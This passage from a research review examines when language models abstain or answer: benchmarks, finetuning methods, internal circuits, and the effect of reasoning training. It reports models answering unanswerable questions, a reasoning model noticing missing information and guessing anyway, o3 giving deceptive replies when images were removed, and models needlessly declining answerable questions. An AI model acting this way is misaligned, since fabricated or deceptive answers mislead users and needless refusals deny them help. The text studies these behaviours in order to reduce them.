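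Averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, giving models the wiki passages raised correct abstentions from 17.1% to 56.4% and the attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3%. But when the models could request up to two further rounds of passages, correct abstentions fell to 46.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if they were the same.

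Thakur and colleagues conclude that finetuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off. Their evidence is that no finetuned model clearly beat the best of the other systems. Trust-Align 3B's 89.3% is within the margin of error of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 87.7%, and Gemini attempted almost twice as many answerable questions.

But this compares a small finetuned model with larger ones, so it doesn't show whether finetuning improved the small model's own trade-off. The results for Abstain-R1 3B, which other researchers had also finetuned from Qwen2.5 3B, allow a closer comparison. With the special prompt that Abstain-R1 uses, the original Qwen model abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the others. Abstain-R1 reached 87.7% and 73.1%. Most of its apparent gain over the 35.7% that Qwen scored without the prompt therefore came from the prompt, but finetuning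 raised correct abstention by another 12 points while reducing attempts by less than 3. That looks more like a real improvement than a higher threshold for answering. Trust-Align 3B reached a similar level of correct abstention but attempted far fewer of the other questions.

The test is also hard for Trust-Align, which was trained to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer. DeclineCraft accepts answers from a model's own knowledge as well. If a model has learned that skeletons drop bones but the search returns only pages about horses, it must abstain under Trust-Align's rule, and DeclineCraft counts that as a missed question. Thakur and colleagues showed the effect in ordinary models by giving them a single passage and telling them to use nothing else. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When they could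 use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

This mismatch can't explain most of Trust-Align's losses, though. In the main test, the five passages included the one the question was based on in 91% of the answerable cases. A model that followed the documents-only rule perfectly would have had to decline at most 9% of those questions, but Trust-Align 3B declined 56%.

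### Teaching the admission without the facts

Several researchers have tried to fix the flaws in abstention training. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, argue that labels based on a model's mistakes teach it which facts it lacks, but not how to notice that it lacks one. They therefore invented technical-sounding terms, checked that none appeared in three search engines or a large collection of pretraining text, and wrote questions that each paired an invented term with a real one. The target answers explained the real term and said that the other did not exist. The labels don't depend on what a particular model knows, so the same data can be used to train any model.

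Researchers finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B 800 times, in pairs that differed only in whether abstention-training questions replaced about 13% of the ordinary training data. On invented terms from subjects left out of the training, Gemma's score typically rose by about 25 points, but Llama's rose by about 1 point or less. When the models wrote about real subjects, the share of true statements rose by less than 1 point in every case. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about 0.3 points. The models said they lacked information about real terms 0.1 to 1.8 points more often, but they ignored the question less often, so they gave substantive answers more often overall.

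Abstention training has only small drawbacks, but there is little evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. A model can probably recognize that a name never appeared in its pretraining data more easily than it can notice that it lacks a fact about a familiar person. The training may also teach the wrong response to new things. A model that has learned to say that an unfamiliar term does not exist would presumably say the same of copper horse armor, and DeclineCraft treats that answer as an error. It would be safer to train the model to say "I don't recognize this term."

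Anthropic has found a similar contrast between narrow and broad training in its work on Claude's character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. These findings bear on abstention only by analogy, because they concern how a model chooses to act. Abstention also requires a model to detect gaps in its knowledge, and a model that was honest in every subject could still fail to notice that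 it had a date wrong.

### Cleaning the labels near the boundary

An and colleagues use the original training method but discard the questions whose labels they trust least. A lucky guess puts a question in the "known" group, and a correct answer in the wrong format puts one in the "unknown" group. These errors are most common in what they call the gray zone, the questions on which the model has only partial knowledge.

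An and colleagues trained a *probe* to find that zone. A probe is a simple classifier, and this one used the model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from the boundary indicates how clear a case it is. The probe did little better than chance on the tenth of questions nearest the boundary. They kept only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the boundary, labeled each as known or unknown by its side, and finetuned the model on those.

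On the reliability measure, Llama 3 8B improved from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ. Qwen3-8B improved from 75.0 to 77.6 on TriviaQA, but only from 59.3 to 59.8 on SciQ. When trained instead on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, Qwen scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, so the ambiguous questions do seem to make worse training data. A simpler filter, which needs no probe, kept only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none. It raised Qwen's TriviaQA score to 76.2, nearly half of the full improvement.

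Abstention training still reduced the number of right answers when the labels were cleaner. In a further test, An and colleagues gave the models passages that contained the answers. Before abstention training, the models answered 71.2% of questions correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. R-Tuning lowered these figures to 61.0% and 11.8%, and a version of the cleaned method lowered them to 55.8% and 9.2%. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, the cleaned method scores higher than no abstention training when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points, and higher than R-Tuning only when a wrong answer loses more than 2.

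## The internal mechanisms that decide between answering and abstaining

The probe that An and colleagues used to clean their labels is evidence that models carry some information about their own limits. Several research groups have studied models' internal mechanisms to find out how that information affects the reply and why it often fails to prevent hallucinations.

### A default that a familiar name switches off

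Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (March 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the question was in the usual format of a conversation with an assistant, the model apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When they dropped the format and had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Finetuning had given the model a new default for conversations without removing its earlier tendency to guess.

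Lindsey and colleagues looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside Claude that tend to accompany a recognizable concept, such as sports or first names. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active when Claude says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation with an assistant, so Claude abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and they seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

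Features specific to the basketball player Michael Jordan activate broader "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Suppose, in made-up units, that the conversation format adds 3 to the "can't answer" signal, an unfamiliar name adds 2, a famous name subtracts 5, and the model abstains if the total is above 1. Batkin, an unfamiliar name, scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the model abstains. Jordan scores 3 − 5 = −2, so it answers. A name that is only fairly familiar might subtract 2.5, for a total of 0.5, and the model would answer even if it knew very little about the person.

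Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features inside Claude. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, it quite consistently answered chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified". But the account is probably incomplete, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model abstain, and the changes that did work were very large compared with the features' normal activity.

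The same mechanism can also explain a hallucination that occurred without any interference. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude said it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude abstained.

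The label "known answer" is therefore too strong, because these features can respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism does more than estimate what the model is likely to know from the names in the question.

A model can also say "I don't know" when it does know the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku played a preschool student. In that role, it said it didn't know the square root of 27, although it answers correctly without the role. It did give the square root of 25. A feature related to difficult problems was active for 27 but not for 25, and when the researchers strengthened it on the easier question, the model became more likely to abstain. Whether the model abstains thus depends on the role and the apparent difficulty of the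 question as well as on what the model knows.

### How much of the computation the evidence covers

The diagram of Claude's mechanism comes from an approximation of the model. As the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains, the researchers first trained a *replacement model*, which substitutes more interpretable parts for some of the original's. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features. They then analyzed each prompt in four steps:

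1. They ran the replacement model on the prompt, copied the original's attention patterns (which determine how information moves between words), and added correction terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. The result is an *attribution graph*.
3. They discarded weak influences and grouped the remaining features by meaning, which they judged from texts that activate each one.
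4. They changed the important features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The fourth step is the most important, because the graph alone describes only the replacement model. The method can't explain why attention went where it did, and nobody can interpret the correction terms. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Understanding a graph took hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

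Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since reproduced many of the study's general findings in small open models. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for this work, they point out that an attribution graph explains a model's response to a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Likewise, the Batkin and Karpathy graphs are good evidence that familiarity can switch off abstention, but they can't show what share of Claude's hallucinations begin that way.

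### What finetuning adds

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined whether finetuned models recognize names with features they already had from pretraining. They used Google's Gemma 2, which comes as a base model with pretraining only and as a chat model that Google also trained to decline some questions. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

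Ferrando and colleagues then searched the base model for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones, for example, separates them by 85 percentage points. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its smallest separation across the four categories and chose those that ranked highest. The top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

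Although these features came from the base model, they affected abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could produce the feature's pattern, it declined far fewer. Both effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The result from altering the weights is more informative, because strengthening the feature meant adding a signal about twice as large as everything else the network was carrying at that point. A signal that large might cause effects that the feature never has in normal use.

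The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Certain *attention heads*, units within the attention layers, normally carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention to known names too. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention to names after finetuning a model on unfamiliar facts.

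A model may have learned about a person without learning the fact in question, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of an upcoming error. In the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers. Comparing its activity before one right and one wrong answer identified the wrong one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model had apparently learned a general concept of missing information that also partly reflects the information the model itself lacks.

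*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and finetuned models more broadly, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models stored facts in nearly the same places before and after finetuning, and the internal pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones changed little. The pattern behind refusals of harmful requests changed much more. Declining a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance, but the result is consistent with Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that finetuning reuses recognition the model already has and attaches a new response to it.

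Name recognition is thus a good candidate for the unidentified trigger for "I don't know" in Kang and colleagues' experiments, where Llama 2 learned to give that answer only to unfamiliar trivia questions. It is a less likely trigger for the MMLU exam questions, which rarely depend on an obscure name.

### A margin between answering and abstaining

Anthropic's account covers a few prompts in one model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a general mechanism in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, some answerable and some not.

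Before a model writes anything, it gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 fragments that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and defined the margin as

Δ = (highest score of any fragment not on the list) − (highest score of any fragment on the list).

If "Yes" scores 18 and "Unfortunately" scores 15, the margin is +3 and the model starts to answer. If the scores are reversed, the margin is −3 and it starts to abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained.

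The *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The average across the models and collections was 0.811, so the margin ranked about four pairs in five correctly. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin and led to an answer, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

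AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model can rank questions well and still put the line between answering and abstaining in the wrong place. Averaging the published results over the ten models shows errors in both directions:

| Collection | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
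| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't contain it | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 27% | 29% |

Nguyen and colleagues studied why models answer when they should abstain, but the models they tested just as often abstained when they should have answered. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 2% of the unanswerable questions but declined 74% of the answerable ones. Its margin still ranked 87.5% of pairs correctly, so a different cutoff would have avoided many of the unnecessary abstentions.

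The measure also counts some good replies as errors. According to one SQuAD passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. The question is whose key figures returned, and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not. The reply is true and corrects the question, but it counts as an unwarranted answer because it doesn't begin with an abstention.

### Finding the components behind the margin

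Each layer of these models contains several attention heads and one *MLP*, which processes the information at each word position. All of these components add their outputs to a running total, from which the model calculates its scores. The margin is therefore approximately a sum,

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ,

where each *v* is one component's contribution and κ is a remainder that comes from none of them. A positive contribution favors answering and a negative one favors abstaining.

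To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a dial that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. They set the dials in three stages:

1. They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they continued the adjustment while also pushing every dial toward 1.
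3. They returned to the settings from the first stage and continued while pushing every dial toward 0.

A component counts as "commitment-promoting" if its dial stays open despite the push toward 0, and as "abstention-promoting" if its dial stays closed despite the push toward 1. The other dials move as pushed, which suggests that their components don't matter much for the decision. The two groups make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 5.2% of the components in the median model. To save computing time, the researchers put dials on only 72 to 87 promising candidates per model, which limited the circuit's size in advance. But when they tried four times as many candidates in three of the models, no circuit gained more than three components.

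The group names are misleading, though. A dial tends to close if the component raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes the model toward answering both kinds of question, and more strongly where the model should abstain. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones counts as commitment-promoting, although it pushes the model toward abstaining only where it should abstain.

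This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models answered more. On average, 31.7% of all decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. AUROC also fell by 0.17, so this group evidently contains much of what distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting group also made the models answer more, with 17.1% of decisions flipping toward answering and 7.8% toward abstaining. But AUROC fell by only 0.03, so that group seems to promote abstention in general, largely regardless of whether a question is answerable.

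The model appears to decide to abstain in its late layers. Through the first 80% of the layers, the contributions add up in favor of answering, even on questions where the model ends up abstaining. On those questions, the total then drops sharply. On questions the model answers wrongly, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, then falls too late or too little for the model to abstain. The components that promote answering also tend to come earlier. In the first 80% of the layers, there are on average 1.8 of them for each component that promotes abstaining, but across all the layers the numbers are nearly equal.

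### What happens when researchers amplify each group

Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied component outputs to amplify commitment-promoting components on answerable questions that the model had declined, and abstention-promoting ones on unanswerable questions that it had answered. The table shows the remaining errors, averaged over the ten models.

| Amplification | Answerable questions declined, commitment-promoting group amplified | Unanswerable questions answered, abstention-promoting group amplified |
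|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 times | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 times | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.8% | 26.3% |

At three times its normal strength, each group of components removes roughly a third of the errors it can affect and causes about as many errors of the other kind. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components, for example, raised the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying either group therefore only moves the models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining.

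With much stronger amplification, the commitment-promoting group almost eliminates unnecessary abstentions, while the abstention-promoting group loses most of its effect. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the normalization in each layer. When one component's output is very large, it dominates the rescaled total, so later layers receive little else. They conclude that a commitment signal can produce an answer by itself, whereas an abstention signal can correct a decision but can't guarantee an abstention.

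The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Any first word outside the list of 17 fragments counts as an answer, even gibberish. Amplifying a component to 1,000 times its normal strength puts the network in a state it never enters in ordinary use. If that makes the first word more or less arbitrary, the word will almost certainly be outside the list. Amplifying randomly chosen components by the same factor would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this effect.

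### Using the signal to make a better decision

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer. It takes the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components as input and estimates the chance that the question is answerable, and the system abstains if that chance is too low. This policy made the right decision on 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit scored about 69%, so the improvement depends on which components are used.

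The policy does better because the margin is a single sum, in which one large contribution can hide many small ones. One KUQ question asks whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which researchers have yet to establish. Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes". A single MLP added 8.27 to the margin, which totaled only 7.94. The policy, which takes each contribution as a separate input, estimated a 9% chance that the question was answerable and abstained.

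Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the accuracy figures imply that unwarranted answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, a modest gain for a developer mainly concerned with hallucination.

The gain also varied by subject, with accuracy rising by 22 points on KUQ but by only 7 or 8 on the other two collections. KUQ questions about unsolved problems and future events often sound unanswerable, so the policy may rely partly on wording, as the robot models did when they abstained without using the images. On two collections not used in its training, the policy still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points. An older method that reads a model's full internal state scored about 79% in the main test, so most of the gain did not require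 locating a circuit.

Making better use of an internal signal also helps only as far as the signal is accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined Gemma 4 31B on short factual questions. The confidence the model stated after answering better predicted whether it would later stand by the answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. In the Karpathy case, too, the error was in the "known answer" signal, which had its usual effect on the reply.

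### On by default or too late

Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, and recognition switches abstention off. In the ten open models, the push to answer builds up first, and abstention has to overcome it. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. "On by default" means that the conversation format is enough to activate the "can't answer" features, while "too late" refers to the layers in which components directly change the scores for the first word. A signal could be active early by default but affect those scores only through later components, in which case Nguyen and colleagues' sum would attribute its effect to those components.

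Differences between the models probably explain some of the contrast. Anthropic trained Claude extensively against hallucination, and even the ten open models differed almost fourfold in the share of unanswerable questions they answered. But Ferrando and colleagues found name recognition in Llama 3.1 8B too, which is one of Nguyen and colleagues' ten models, so recognition features and late abstention can exist in the same network. No one has yet tested whether the conversation format alone switches abstention on in the open models.

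The type of question seems at least as important. The Batkin question contains an unfamiliar name, while the question about multiple sclerosis contains nothing unfamiliar. If familiar subjects suppress abstention in open models as they do in Claude, the default of abstaining is already off for questions like the one about multiple sclerosis, and the model needs some other sign that no answer exists. The same ten models answered 39% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD but 10% of those in MuSiQue, so how the information is missing has a large effect.

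Different triggers for abstaining may still lead to a partly shared response. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B pairs of questions that differed in a single detail. One set asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with or without the year that identifies the version. Another asked who wrote a novel that was either real or invented. A third paired harmful requests with harmless ones. For each set, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. Adding the difference from one set also changed how often the model abstained on the other kinds of question. It made the model abstain more on answerable questions too, so the shared part seems to control how readily the model abstains rather than how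 well it recognizes when it should.

The two studies also used different evidence. Lindsey and colleagues explained a few prompts in detail and chose cases where their method worked, while Nguyen and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions and sorted components by a rule that can mislabel them. It would be fairer to compare the methods on the same questions in one open model, and public tools can already draw attribution graphs for Qwen3-4B.

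The result would matter to developers because the two accounts suggest different remedies. If most hallucinations occur because a familiar name switches abstention off, finetuning data should include many questions about famous people to which the model doesn't know the answers. If the model already registers that an answer is missing but the signal is too weak to make it abstain, a separate component that reads the signal could help without further finetuning. A weak signal may explain why a reasoning model can notice a missing premise and answer anyway.

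## How reasoning training weakened abstention and one example brought it back

Reasoning models are much better than ordinary ones at mathematics, programming and science. But in June 2025, AbstentionBench showed that models finetuned to reason abstained much less often than the models they were built from when a question had no answer. In November 2026, two researchers nearly doubled the rate of correct abstention in a small reasoning model by training it on a single incomplete arithmetic problem.

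### Six reasons to abstain

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. With their own additions, the collection has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions by the reason to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
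- The question has a false premise, such as that George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer is a matter of opinion, such as who is the most innovative living inventor.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, like the weight of the dog that needs prednisone.
- It is unclear what the person means, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

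For mathematics and science, the researchers took existing exam problems and deleted everything before the final question. They also kept the complete versions to measure accuracy and abstention on the same material.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. It counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is too imprecise to rank models a point or two apart, but it can't easily explain a 20-point gap, because random mistakes make two models look more alike. The judge also saw the label for whether the model should have abstained, which may have made it generous, but probably to all the models.

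### Two reasoning models and the models they came from

The 20 models are old, so most of their scores are now only of historical interest. One comparison still matters, between two reasoning models and the ordinary instruction-following models their developers made them from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, finetuned from it | 81% | 46% |
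| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, finetuned from it | 80% | 43% |

Abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. The paper's summary gives this as a 24% drop, but in relative terms the models lost about a third of their correct abstentions. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science problems, where reasoning models are strongest.

Two pairs are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, doesn't fit the pattern. Its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning GPT-4o. A model can evidently reason at length and still abstain fairly often, so the details of training must matter.

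The written reasoning shows more clearly what goes wrong. One problem is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground, but the problem doesn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The s1.1 model soon wrote that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths, compared the results with the four answer options, and chose 6√2 meters per second, which it had just described as very high.

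This happened in other cases too. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found many more expressions of uncertainty. But it also found more of them on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which had learned to write "Wait" and check its work. Some of the apparent recognition that a question can't be answered is therefore just a habit of expressing doubt.

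### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Developers usually release only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell which stage of training changed its behavior. But the Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1, published a copy of the model after each of three training stages. The first stage was supervised finetuning. The second, *direct preference optimization*, trained the model on pairs of replies to favor the one that people or other models had rated higher. The third was reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which the model gets a reward if a program confirms that its answer is right or that it followed an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each copy.

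| Stage | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised finetuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference optimization | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference optimization helped most, adding 10 points of recall at both sizes. Supervised finetuning helped only the larger model. It improved abstention for most of the six reasons, but in the smaller model it sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the finetuning data contained few such questions. That would fit the blind-guess account, in which a model's default depends on the replies it learned to give in similar situations.

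Training with verifiable rewards lowered abstention recall by one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that such rewards harm abstention, but the drop is small compared with the 20 and 28 points that the reasoning models lost. The training barely changed accuracy either, so it may have been too light to show what more of it would do. The earlier gains are also uncertain, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench.

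### More reasoning and a better prompt

Longer reasoning did not reliably improve abstention in two models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. They cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 word fragments and made it answer. As the limit rose, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of incomplete math problems and fell on another. For o1, recall on incomplete science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and it hardly changed on two sets of math problems.

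The decline was clearer in a newer model, GPT 5.4. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures with instructions for a robot, including instructions the robot could not carry out as stated, and GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. Across six models, abstention was most common (41.3%) when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, and least common (2.6%) when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

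Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. They instructed the model to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or made a false assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The prompt roughly describes the test, so it probably helped more there than it would elsewhere.

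They recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it addresses what they call models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". But an instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks. If a few sentences make a model abstain on the right questions, as their own result suggests, it must already have had some ability to recognize them.

### Scores of later models

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it gave the reasoning version tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Some programming tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some search tools returned only errors, and some requests referred to an image that wasn't attached.

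The effect was largest where the test resembled the training. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of image questions, its previous reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. On AbstentionBench, which covers many more situations, abstention recall rose only from 44% to 53%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports abstention recall for three models from late 2025 on six of the AbstentionBench datasets, one for each reason to abstain.

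| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Unclear what the person means | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| A matter of opinion | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Math problem with a missing detail | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answer may have changed | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The percentages suggest that each dataset contributed at most a few dozen unanswerable questions, so small differences mean little. The bottom row may also be misleading. AbstentionBench counts the questions in that row as unanswerable because their answers changed between October and December 2024, after the models it originally tested were trained. A model trained on later data may have learned the new answers, in which case it need not abstain.

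All three models still answered about a third or more of the incomplete math problems instead of abstaining. These models are no longer among the strongest, but the newer GPT-6 Sol has a similar problem. It almost never chose "I don't know" on medical questions with no valid answer.

### Why a model learns always to finish

The reward is a plausible cause. In typical reinforcement learning for reasoning, every problem has a known answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reply "there is not enough information" is also always false in training, because every problem contains the information needed to solve it. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to make an assumption and continue when something seems to be missing.

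Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards bias models toward definite answers, and Li and Gu (2026) develop the idea in *AbstentionOPSD*. They describe a learned tendency to commit to an answer, which overrides problems the model has already detected. One of their examples asks how much six weeks of physical therapy cost at $125 an hour. Qwen3-4B wrote that the problem didn't give the number or length of the sessions. It then wrote that "the problem is likely expecting a numerical answer", assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

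The best evidence that reasoning training is responsible comes from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), which compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at correctly answering answerable ones. The reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern, even though the prompt warned every model that information might be missing and told it to stop as soon as it noticed a gap.

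The comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the rest of the reasoning training, though. DeepSeek R1 Distill, for example, learned by imitating the output of a larger reasoning model, so rewards could have affected its behavior only through that output.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people and analyzed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions, and probably longer. The missing information typically came up within the first quarter of the reasoning, which then continued.

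### A model as its own teacher

If a reasoning model already notices that information is missing, training may only need to change what it does next. Li and Gu had also worked on the earlier study of a Qwen3 model that noticed missing information more often than it abstained. They started from the observation that such models abstain more when given a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. They wanted the model to behave the same way without the instruction.

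Their training example is an arithmetic problem with its first sentence removed. The price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the question is how much a 36-minute call costs. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the problem no longer gives the price of the first 16.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The *student* sees only the problem, and training changes its weights. The *teacher* sees the instruction and the problem, and its weights stay fixed. Each update has four steps:

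1. The student writes 32 responses to the payphone problem.
2. The teacher reads each response and, at every position, calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next word fragment.
3. A formula measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce that difference.

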